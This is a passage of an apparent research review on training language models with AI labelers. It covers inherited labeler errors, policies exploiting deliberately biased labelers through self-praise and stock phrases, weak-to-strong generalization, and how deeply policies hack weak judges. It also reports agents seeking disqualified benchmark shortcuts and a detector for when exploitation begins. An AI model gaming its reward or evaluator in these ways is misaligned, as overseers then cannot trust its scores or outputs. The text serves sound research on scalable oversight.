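| Accepted wrong answers that other labelers rejected | 9% |
| Rejected right answers because of a strict threshold | 17–27% |
| Accepted long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejected most right answers to certain kinds of question | 77–87% |

The labeler's errors related to answer length and kind of question carried over to the policy most, probably because a policy can write a long answer to any question and recognize a kind of question it has seen before.

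### Twelve verdicts and 187 capitals

Yue and Vance noticed in the training data that the labelers often rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states. They wrote a test asking for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama answered correctly for 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones.

After training with Qwen3.5-9B as the labeler at its strictest setting, Llama said "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 questions about capitals of former states, but to only 1% of those about capitals of present-day states. Of the 750 training questions, 17 had asked for the capital of a former state. Llama had answered 12 of these correctly, and the labeler had rejected 11 of those correct answers.

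Some of this loss came from strictness alone. The researchers also trained policies with an answer key that rejected right answers at random, often enough to make the policies say "I don't know" about as often as those trained by AI labelers. With this answer key, Llama declined to name about 50% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Qwen about 19%. With labelers of the policies' own size, at the same level of strictness, the figures were 89–98% for Llama and 53–82% for Qwen.

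To test whether the twelve verdicts caused the extra loss, the researchers copied another labeler's rejections onto the training questions and changed only its verdicts on those twelve answers.

| Former-state answers rejected in training, out of 12 | Known former-state capitals Llama refused | Known former-state capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
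| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The effect was even clearer with a more lenient labeler that accepted as many answers as the answer key. Llama refused 5% of the questions about former-state capitals when the labeler accepted all twelve training answers and 90% when it rejected them all. Each average comes from three runs, but the ranges (0–13% and 79–100%) didn't overlap.

Rejecting other kinds of question did not have this effect. When artificial labelers rejected whole categories of questions, but none about capitals, the policies said "I don't know" to about two-thirds or more of new questions but to at most 2% of those about the former-state capitals.

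The trained policies could still name most of the capitals for which they had answered "I don't know". When the researchers blocked that response during generation, Llama gave the right capital for 95% of the former states it had previously declined to answer about, and Qwen did so for 90%. For Yugoslavia, for example, Llama again answered "Belgrade".

### Why the policy became more extreme than its labeler

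At its strictest setting, the OLMo labeler rejected 84% of Llama's right answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. After training on those verdicts, Llama refused 89% and 5%, respectively. The gap between the two kinds was therefore 38 percentage points in the labeler's rejections and 84 in the policy's refusals. Across the four labelers in this test, Llama refused between 62% and 95% of the former-state capitals that its labeler would have accepted.

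The reward rule explains part of this. With the OLMo labeler, answers about former states earned an average reward of 0.16 and answers about present-day states earned 0.54, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. If the policy can tell the two kinds of question apart but can't predict which answers the labeler will accept, it earns the most by saying "I don't know" to every question about a former state and answering every question about a present-day one.

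GRPO probably increases the difference because it scales rewards within each group. In a group of eight, a single "I don't know" has an advantage of about +2.47 if the other seven answers are rejected, the same as an accepted answer would have in its place, and about −2.47 if the other seven are accepted.

Expected reward explains only part of Llama's refusals. When the researchers set the labeler Qwen3.5-9B to accept as many answers as the answer key, it rejected only 30% of Llama's right answers about former states. Answering should therefore have earned more reward than refusing, but Llama refused 42% of these questions. A formula based only on expected reward also failed to explain the differences between labelers. The effect was weaker in the Qwen policy, which usually refused a smaller share of questions about the capitals of former states than its labeler rejected. But it also refused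 many questions where the labeler would have accepted its answer.

### Why accuracy and a majority vote did not help

A developer watching accuracy and the share of "I don't know" answers would probably miss this loss, because the labelers changed which questions the policies refused but had little effect on how many. At the strictest setting, policies trained by real labelers refused 25.5 of every 100 new questions despite knowing the answer, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with equally strict random rejections.

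In the experiment that raised refusals on questions about former-state capitals from 5% to 90%, the policies with the larger loss said "I don't know" less often overall, on 6% of new questions compared with 8%. Their average reward, recalculated with the answer key, was 71.4 out of 100 compared with 74.1. This small drop in reward was the only sign of the loss in the overall figures, because 11 of the 750 ordinary test questions asked for a former-state capital that Llama knew.

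*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports a similar problem in reward models with 86 million to 2 billion parameters. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the preference labels halved the reward signal but barely changed the models' accuracy on pairs of answers. With half the labels corrupted, using the reward model to pick the best of several answers worked no better than picking at random.

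On PopQA, the labelers mostly rejected the same right answers, which limits how much a majority vote can help. Of the right answers each labeler rejected, at least two of the other three also rejected 76% to 88%. Yue and Vance trained policies on the majority verdict of five labelers, adjusted to accept the same share of answers, 35%. The majority distinguished right from wrong answers better than the individual labelers did, but it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers. After training, the Qwen policy refused to give 85% of the former-state capitals it had known, and the Llama policy refused to give 95%.

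Stronger models might not make a much better jury. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together were worth only about two independent votes. A more lenient jury would have rejected only two to four of the twelve answers and so might have done less damage, but Yue and Vance didn't train a policy with one.

### A labeler's correct knowledge hardly spreads either

If labelers' mistakes about single answers don't carry over to other answers, their correct verdicts might not either. Yue and Vance tested this with three well-informed sources of reward: the answer key, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Qwen3.5-9B with the reference answer in its prompt. They compared the trained policies with a rule that required no training. The untrained policy answered each question 32 times and gave its most common answer, but said "I don't know" on the questions where its answers agreed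 least. It said "I don't know" exactly as often as the trained policy did.

Policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule on a scale from 0 to 100. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and those whose labeler saw the reference scored 1.0 point above it, but neither gain was clearly different from zero. Training did save computation, because the trained policy needed one answer instead of 32.

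With Sonnet as the labeler, about 2.0 answers per 100 new questions went from wrong to right and 1.5 went from right to wrong. Training without any outside knowledge also changed some answers in both directions. After subtracting that effect, the researchers estimated that a well-informed labeler corrected about one answer in 100. The labeler isn't available when the policy answers new questions, and accepting "Belgrade" for Yugoslavia during training can't teach the policy who directed a particular film.

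This suggested that the policy could supply its own reward. Before training, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". Averaged over both policies and all three collections, the result was 0.2 points below training with the real answer key (95% interval: 1.1 below to 0.7 above). Qwen refused to name only 9% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Llama refused 11%.

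The method depends on the policy being right when its answers agree. On TriviaQA questions, Qwen was overconfident. When 20 to 25 of its 32 answers agreed, the shared answer was right only 47% of the time, and training on these answers left the policy 3.4 points below one trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 matching answers fixed this, but a developer needs some questions with known answers to choose that number.

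The answer key also had errors, so matching it was not the best possible result. On NQ-open, the key compared answers with short reference texts and rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that a separate check accepted. The rejections affected all kinds of questions, and four of the six Qwen runs ended with "I don't know" to everything. Those policies had also lost knowledge. When forced to answer, they got 4% of new questions right, down from 26% before training. Across all three collections, policies trained with Sonnet scored 2.0 points higher than those trained on their own majority answers. Policies whose labeler saw the reference scored 3.1 points higher on PopQA and NQ-open, the two collections on which the researchers tested that labeler.

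### Does the result depend on being able to say "I don't know"?

The loss extended beyond capitals to questions of the form "In what country is X?", where the labelers had also rejected many right answers. Yue and Vance tested the trained policies on 2,569 new questions from PopQA. After training on the AI labels, Llama refused 83% of the country questions that it had answered correctly and consistently before, compared with 42% after training with equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. But under the more lenient setting that matched the answer key, the labelers caused no extra loss on these questions.

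All these policies could earn half the reward by refusing. Egashira and colleagues point out that without such an option, training on a kind of question stalls if the labeler rejects every answer to it. The policy therefore seems to learn refusal from consistent rejection only if it has an alternative that the labeler accepts. Chat assistants often have one, because they can hedge or decline. Yue and Vance tried to extend their work to a task with harmless and harmful requests, but the labelers' rejections of harmless answers did not cluster in any category, so the task could not test this idea.

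The strict threshold also mattered. In another experiment, the researchers left the labelers at their default threshold and raised the reward for "I don't know" to 0.85. The resulting policies lost no more former-state capitals than did policies that were trained with the answer key and said "I don't know" equally often. But the Qwen policy gave about twice as many wrong answers as it did with the answer key, so the higher reward was a poor substitute for a stricter labeler.

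In a further 446 runs, three smaller policies also inherited patterns of rejection, though more weakly. The finding that knowledge survives training depends on the KL penalty. Without it, between 22% and 94% of the answers to new questions changed, and in two Llama runs with a lenient labeler, accuracy fell from about 75% to 39%. One small policy trained without the penalty answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, because its labeler accepted that sentence. A wrong answer can spread this widely if it fits almost any question.

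### Biases added to a labeler on purpose

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied inherited preferences about form in longer, open-ended answers. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health questions, with the larger Qwen3.5-27B as the labeler. To create a known bias, they added a bonus to the labeler's ordinary rubric score:

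$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{ordinary}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 if not. The feature was particular words, a blessing or friendly closing, praise for the answer itself, or a fixed format. The researchers tested each feature on both tasks. They considered exploitation to have started once the bonus had visibly raised the reward and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

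The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. To explain the differences in timing, the researchers compared how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. They used an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers. For example, if half of the successful answers and a third of the unsuccessful ones have the feature, the odds are 1 and 0.5, and the ratio is 2.

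| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Friendly closing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Features that tended to appear in good answers spread sooner, probably because ordinary improvement also made them more common. This is close to the conditional advantage that Egashira and colleagues measured, but with only six runs, other differences between the features could explain the timing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two biases the policy didn't exploit involved features it rarely wrote, which would also give them low exposure.

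Once exploitation began, most of the features spread quickly, but the fixed format spread slowly. When the researchers asked the untrained policy directly for each feature, it produced the format correctly only 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time. Changing the size of the bonus barely changed how fast the format spread.

The biases also reduced or reversed the benefit of training. On a separate instruction-following test, the policy scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training with the ordinary labeler. Policies that exploited a biased labeler scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On the health benchmark, ordinary training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The policies that exploited the bonus for particular words or a friendly closing improved slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2, but the one that exploited the bonus for self-praise fell to 36.1.

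Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to find where exploitation starts in training logs. The agent could read the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early and late answers to find a suspicious feature, measured how common that feature was at the steps in between, and narrowed down where the increase began. The best version missed the starting step by an average of 20 steps and cost about five cents per run. General-purpose coding agents detected exploitation in all six runs but misplaced its start by 33 to 70 steps on average. Monitors that examined sampled steps separately failed to detect exploitation in three of the six runs.

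This comparison included only runs with exploitation, so it doesn't measure false alarms. Each run also had only one added bias. The agent sometimes misidentified the problem. In the health run that rewarded particular words, it found the repeated phrase "feel free" but labeled the problem as answers getting longer. A developer who relied on that label might penalize length and leave the bonus for the phrase in place.

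## Can a policy become better than the labeler that trains it?

A policy can become better than its labeler if it already has the ability the task requires and the labels are right often enough to draw that ability out. A labeler that gets 60% of questions right can't teach a more capable policy the answers to the other 40%, but the policy may already know many of them from its initial training on text. This is compatible with Yue and Vance's finding that a labeler's knowledge hardly spreads to new questions, because the knowledge in this case comes from the policy. Most of the evidence comes from policies that learned to reproduce a weak labeler's answers, and less comes from reinforcement learning on a weak labeler's judgments.

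### Training GPT-4 on a much weaker model's labels

The standard experiment comes from OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, so they used a small model in place of the people. Their pretrained models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

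The researchers first fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new questions. They then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct answers to measure how well it could do with perfect labels. The paper calls the labeler the weak supervisor and the policy the strong student.

To compare results across tasks, the researchers calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

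$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained policy} - \text{labeler}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{labeler}}$$

The ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct answers. If the labeler scores 60, the ceiling is 90 and the policy trained on the labeler's answers scores 75, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A policy that only matches its labeler has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. The measure is unstable when the labeler is close to the ceiling. For example, if the labeler scores 60 and the ceiling is 62, a one-point change in the policy's score changes the PGR by 0.5.

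| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Above 0.2 even with very weak labelers, and often above 0.5 for the largest policies |
| Finding the best first move in a chess puzzle | Near 0 with the weakest labelers, and sometimes above 0.4 when labeler and policy were close in size |
| Predicting which of two ChatGPT answers a person preferred | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

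The policy beat its labeler in nearly every combination of models. But the results were worst on the preference task, which is the closest to AI-feedback training because it amounts to fitting a preference model. Burns and colleagues didn't train a policy against these preference models. They concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further research.

The language tasks may have gone well because the larger models needed little teaching. On many of the seven datasets the researchers checked, the largest models did about as well with five worked examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning. The researchers also warn that the models' pretraining text came from people who could do these tasks, which may have made the ability unusually easy to draw out. A future model would not have human examples of its superhuman abilities to learn from.

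### Correcting the labeler's mistakes or copying them

The policy gains wherever it answers correctly despite a wrong label, and loses wherever it gets a question wrong that the labeler got right. If $c$ is the share of questions of the first kind and $n$ the share of the second,

$$\text{policy accuracy} = \text{labeler accuracy} + c - n$$

Suppose the labeler answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. If the policy corrects 200 of the labeler's 400 mistakes but gets 50 of the other 600 questions wrong, it answers 750 correctly, or 75 percent, as in the example above. If it reproduces all 400 mistakes, it can't do better than the labeler.

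With unlimited labels and a perfect fit, the policy would copy the labeler exactly and the PGR would be zero. In the experiments, larger policies copied fewer of the labeler's mistakes than smaller ones, although all were trained to match the labels. Copying was still a problem when the policy was much larger than the labeler. Its true accuracy often rose at first, then fell before the end of the first pass through the data. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have added about 5 percentage points to the PGR on the preference task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that peak requires an answer key.

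Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the policy for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the weakest labeler and the largest policy, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The added term slightly hurt the performance of smaller policies, and presumably also strengthens any false beliefs the policy already has. Training a series of intermediate-sized models, each on the labels of the one before, improved results in chess but not on the preference task.

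### When theory guarantees a gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the policy improves on its labeler by at least the amount by which it fails to fit the labels. They considered tasks in which the answer is a number, such as a quality score. If $d$ is the average squared difference between two sets of scores, then

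$$d(\text{policy}, \text{truth}) \le d(\text{labeler}, \text{truth}) - d(\text{policy}, \text{labeler})$$

The last term is called the misfit. The guarantee requires that the policy can represent the true scores, and that training finds the closest scores to the labeler's that the policy can represent. The set of scoring functions the policy can represent must also be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. The proof is geometric. Training moves from the labeler's scores to the nearest point of a convex set that contains the truth. The lines from that point to the labeler's scores and to the truth form at least a right angle. As in Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from labeler to truth is therefore at least the squared distance from labeler to trained policy plus the squared distance from trained policy to truth.

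Suppose four answers all have a true quality of 5, and the labeler scores them 5, 7, 7 and 9. The policy represents the answers as equivalent, so it has to give them the same score, and the closest fit is 7.

| | Calculation | Average squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler from truth | (0 + 4 + 4 + 16)/4 | 6 |
| Policy from labeler | (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 | 2 |
| Policy from truth | (4 + 4 + 4 + 4)/4 | 4 |

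The policy's error is 6 − 2 = 4, which matches the formula. The policy has removed the scatter in the labeler's scores, but like the labeler, it consistently scores two points too high. A policy flexible enough to reproduce all four scores would have no misfit, so it would be no more accurate than the labeler.

In experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain was almost equal to the misfit. When the policy can only approximate the truth, or is trained on a limited number of labels, the formula needs extra error terms, which shrink as the approximation improves and the number of labels grows. The convexity condition holds if fine-tuning adjusts only the last layer of a network, but usually fails if it adjusts the whole network. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification and partly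 relaxed the convexity condition by considering weighted averages of several policies.

A policy may also be unable to copy its labeler exactly because it has seen too few labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyzes this effect in a simple linear case where the labeler and policy have the same capacity.

### Why similar questions help

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how similarities between examples can let a policy correct its labeler's mistakes. Suppose a labeler marks a film review as negative because it contains the word "horrible", although the reviewer loved the film and was describing the villain. Other reviewers write much the same thing in different words, and the labeler marks their reviews correctly. If the policy treats paraphrases alike, it can't learn the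 wrong label without also getting some of those other reviews wrong, so it fits the data better by ignoring the wrong label.

The condition applies to any sufficiently large group of correctly labeled examples that the policy gets right. If the group makes up a share $s$ of all the correctly labeled examples, its neighbors must include more than a share $cs$ of the wrongly labeled ones. Two examples are neighbors if, for instance, one is a paraphrase of the other. A high $c$ means that few wrongly labeled examples are isolated from correctly labeled ones.

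Let $\alpha$ be the labeler's error rate, which must be below one half, and let $e$ be the share of labels that the trained policy contradicts. If the policy always gives neighbors the same answer and fits the labels reasonably well, its true error rate is at most

$$e + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

This is lower than the labeler's own error rate when

$$e < \tfrac{3}{2}\,c\,\alpha$$

The policy has to fit most of the labels, and the mislabeled examples have to be well connected to correctly labeled ones. The bound has another term if the policy sometimes gives neighboring examples different answers.

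Lang and colleagues tested the condition on film reviews. Their labeler was only a rule, which marked a review as positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible" and negative if the reverse was true. The policy was a simple classifier built on a pretrained model's representation of the text. The policy's figures are the worst from five runs:

| True opinion of the review | Wrong labels ($\alpha$) | Measured $c$ | Labels the policy contradicted ($e$) | Policy's true error |
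|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 35% |

For negative reviews, $e$ was below the required 14%, and the policy corrected most of the rule's mistakes. For positive reviews, $e$ was not below the required 25%, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The policy showed no gain over the rule on these reviews, and in its worst run it did slightly worse. The policy also did much better than chance on reviews that contained neither word, although it had seen no labels for them. A policy that only counted words could have reproduced the rule perfectly without learning anything more.

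The blind spots in the previous section are close to the worst case for this theory. When a labeler rejects nearly all correct answers about the capitals of former states, most neighbors of a wrongly judged answer are also wrongly judged, so the policy can learn the labeler's pattern of errors without contradicting any correct verdicts.

Both theorems also assume that training fits the labels as closely as possible, whereas reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward the answers with the highest scores. In the example with four equally good answers, GRPO would give the answer that the labeler scored 9 an advantage of +1.41. If a consistent error caused that score, training would magnify the error. A preference model fitted to the labels may first remove some of the random error, but it leaves the consistent errors for the policy to exploit.

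### Labelers no larger than the policy

Lee and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that reinforcement learning can work without a labeler stronger than the policy. They first measured how often three sizes of PaLM 2 agreed with human raters on which of two summaries was better. The Large model agreed 78.0% of the time, the Small model 73.8% and the Extra-Small model 62.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The human raters had been confident about these comparisons, so agreement on closer cases was probably lower.

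The researchers then used the largest and smallest models as labelers for an Extra-Small policy, and people compared the trained policy's answers with those of the starting policy:

| Task | Labeler | Trained policy preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Large, through a preference model | 71% |
| Summaries | Extra-Small, through a preference model | 68% |
| Summaries | Extra-Small, scoring answers directly | 74% |
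| Helpful dialogue | Large, through a preference model | 63% |
| Helpful dialogue | Extra-Small, scoring answers directly | 66% |

Replacing the Large labeler with the Extra-Small one reduced agreement with people by 15 points, but the preference rate fell by only 3 points, a drop that was not statistically significant. One possible reason is that much of the smaller model's disagreement with people was random. For example, the order of the two summaries affected smaller labelers' verdicts more. The researchers cancelled some of this effect by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts.

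In the last row, the labeler was the same checkpoint that the policy started from. The 66% therefore means that people preferred the trained policy's answers to the labeler's own, which is direct evidence that a policy can become better than its labeler. This fits the idea that recognizing a good answer is easier than writing one every time. The policy could already write good answers occasionally, so training only had to make it do so more consistently.

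The summary results are less clear, because the starting policy had learned from summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts. People preferred summaries from the policy trained with the Large labeler to these human-written ones 79% of the time, so some of the gain may have come from undoing habits the policy had picked up from mediocre examples. The experiments also cover only short, familiar tasks on which a wrong verdict does little damage, and they provide no ceiling from which to calculate a PGR.

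### How much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning?

The quality of the examples matters in other AI-feedback experiments too. Developers often fine-tune a policy on one model's demonstrations and then take preference labels from another. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, traced much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback to labelers that were stronger than the model that wrote the demonstrations. If GPT-3.5 writes the demonstrations and GPT-4 judges the answers, the policy improves partly because GPT-4 is the stronger model, and it might have improved as much from demonstrations by GPT-4. An improvement during reinforcement learning therefore isn't enough to show that a policy has become better than its labeler, though a stronger labeler doesn't explain Lee and colleagues' result in dialogue, where no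 stronger model was involved.

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) removed the stronger teacher and used a small model to supply both the demonstrations and the preference labels for a larger one. The models had 2, 7 and 70 billion parameters, and the tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely.

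After fine-tuning on the small model's demonstrations, the larger model did better than the small one on every task, though not as well as it did with correct demonstrations. The researchers then trained it on the small model's preferences using direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy to favor the preferred answer in each pair without a separate preference model. Even after several rounds with fresh answers, this added little or nothing and sometimes made the policy worse.

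The problem was the strength of the KL penalty. With perfect preferences on the mathematics task, a weak penalty worked best, because the policy had to change a lot to unlearn the mistakes in its demonstrations. With the small model's preferences, a weak penalty let the policy exploit the labeler's errors. A strong penalty prevented this but kept the policy too close to its flawed starting point.

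Ye and colleagues proposed using the same preferences to repair the demonstrations instead. They split the demonstrations in half, train a model on each half, and have each model write new answers to the prompts in the other half. They replace an existing answer when the labeler prefers the new one, changing at most 15% of the demonstrations per round. They then train a new policy from the original pretrained model, so it doesn't inherit the earlier policy's habits.

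A poor labeler can still help. Suppose 400 of 1,000 demonstrations are correct, and 500 of the proposed replacements are correct, independently of the demonstrations. In 300 cases, a correct proposal competes with a wrong demonstration, and in 200 cases, a wrong proposal competes with a correct demonstration. A labeler that picks the correct answer 70% of the time makes 210 improvements and 60 harmful replacements. Without the 15% limit, the number of correct demonstrations would rise from 400 to 550. The comparisons are necessary, because accuracy fell when the researchers replaced demonstrations without asking the labeler.

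This method beat DPO in all four combinations of models and tasks. It also did better in a study where people had one or two minutes to write each demonstration and up to a minute to make each comparison. In that study, one person wrote that a "random forest", a machine learning method, was a natural forest missing from maps, and another person replaced this with the model's correct explanation. But people accepted fewer replacements in the second round, so the benefit may run out. The researchers tested only DPO and caution that reinforcement learning with a separate reward model may behave differently.

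### Automated researchers and the 2026 results

AI agents discovered the methods with the largest PGR on a preference task. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using labels from a half-billion-parameter one, to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

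Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe several of the methods, many of which rely heavily on what the larger model already knows. One method, with a PGR of 0.78, takes the untrained larger model's probability that one answer is better than the other, estimates how often the labeler errs on comparisons of that kind, and combines the two by Bayes' rule. This is the earlier calculation of the share of accepted answers that are right, with the larger model's probability in place of the policy's accuracy.

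Suppose the larger model gives answer A a 20% chance of being better than answer B, and the labeler is right 60% of the time whichever answer is better. If the labeler picks A, that chance rises to just 27%, so training still treats B as probably better.

A method like this needs a larger model whose own preferences are informative. The agents' best method also worked on new tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 for checking mathematics and 0.47 for checking code. Their second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in code, where the larger model's untrained predictions were much weaker.

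The results did not carry over to a production model. When the researchers tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4, the score rose by half a point, which was within the margin of error. They attribute this to how they asked the model for its preferences, which produced only a weak signal. Anthropic's summary calls this method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues report that its PGR was 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 may never have been tried at that scale.

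The search also depended on an answer key. The agents could not see it, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR score calculated from it. A developer without a key can't run such a search and would have to hope that a method found on another task carries over. The agents also looked for shortcuts, such as always choosing the most common answer to a mathematics problem, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

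A follow-up had more success with larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents design training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had developed them on. This is evidence that a training method can carry over to a larger model, but the researchers used public benchmarks, not a weak labeler, to score the methods.

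Other work tries to use only the reliable part of a weak model's guidance. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict from the labeler's internal activations whether each label is correct, and keeps only the labels that are likely to be right. Direct-OPD, which *Allspark* (2026) summarizes, is closer to reinforcement learning. It takes a weak model that has already been through reinforcement learning and rewards the stronger policy for answers that this training made more probable in the weak model:

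$$r = \ln \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{answer})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{answer})}$$

If training raises an answer's probability in the weak model from 1% to 3%, the reward for that answer is about 1.1. The stronger policy therefore learns from the direction of the weak model's change and doesn't have to copy its answers. The quality of the weak model's training still limits the quality of the reward.

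*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of change to speed up training, but not to determine which answers are correct. A program verifies the answers and supplies the reward, so the method needs a task with checkable answers. The weak model only enlarges updates that the verified reward already supports, in the direction that its own training moved it. Policies trained this way reached higher scores with fewer updates than those trained by existing methods. Their answers were more like those of policies trained on the verified reward alone than like the weak model's.

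## Does a wider capability gap make the problem worse?

A wider capability gap probably makes the problem worse, but no experiment has yet separated its effect from that of the labeler's own quality. In the most direct test so far, policies exploited a labeler less deeply when it was better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. This ability predicted exploitation better than the labeler's capability lead over the policy did. But the test used only labelers about as capable as the policy or more so, and developers of the most capable models face the untested case, where the labeler is clearly weaker than the policy.

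### Two accounts

If exploitation depends on how far the policy's skill exceeds the labeler's, as the gap account holds, a developer could keep the problem constant by improving the labeler as fast as the policy. If it depends on the labeler's own errors, as the labeler account holds, a weak policy can find those errors just as well as a strong one can, so a better labeler would help but a weaker policy would not.

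Most experiments don't separate the effect of a wider gap from the effect of a weaker labeler. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that a policy exploited its labeler sooner when they weakened the labeler, but weakening the labeler also widens the gap. Changing only the policy is more informative because it varies the gap while the labeler's quality stays fixed. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with policies of three sizes and the same weak labeler. Exploitation rose similarly for all three, which favors the view that the labeler's quality matters more than the gap.

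Wang (2026) notes in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* that earlier results conflict. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters over-optimized about equally, though they said this contradicted other internal findings. Pan and colleagues (2022) found that more capable agents can exploit a flawed reward more, and that this exploitation sometimes jumps suddenly at a certain level of ability.

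An experiment can distinguish between the accounts only if it pairs each of several policies with each of several labelers, so that some pairings have a similar capability gap but different labelers. Wang ran a small experiment of this kind.

### Two small policies and eight labelers

The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the task was GSM8K, a set of school math problems. After brief fine-tuning on worked solutions, the policies solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. Eight labelers with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families, then trained them in 12 pairings and 42 runs. Each labeler saw the problem and the policy's solution but no reference answer. It replied yes or no without reasoning first. The reward was its calibrated probability of yes, with no KL penalty.

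Wang measured a labeler's quality by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With $b$ for the policy's accuracy before training, the labeler's lead over the policy is

$$\text{lead} = \ln\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}} - \ln\frac{b}{1-b}$$

For a labeler with an AUC of 0.844 and a policy with 33% accuracy, the lead is 1.69 + 0.71, or 2.40. The lead compares the labeler's skill at judging with the policy's skill at solving, because Wang recorded the solving accuracy of only two labelers.

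To measure exploitation, Wang set each labeler's threshold so that it accepted 80% of the untrained policy's right answers, and then tracked its false-positive rate $f$. If $f_0$ is the rate before training, the depth of exploitation is

$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0}$$

The Qwen labeler with 3 billion parameters accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at first and 86% late in training, which gives a depth of 0.81. A depth of 1 would mean it accepted every wrong answer.

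The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which started at 33% accuracy. The depth is an average over steps 101 to 150.

| Labeler | AUC before training | Held-out answers accepted, before and after 150 steps | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps | Depth of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 9% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
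| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 11% | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 2% | 0.99 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 21% | 0.85 |

Acceptance also rose for the larger policy in every pairing where Wang recorded it. Average held-out accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings.

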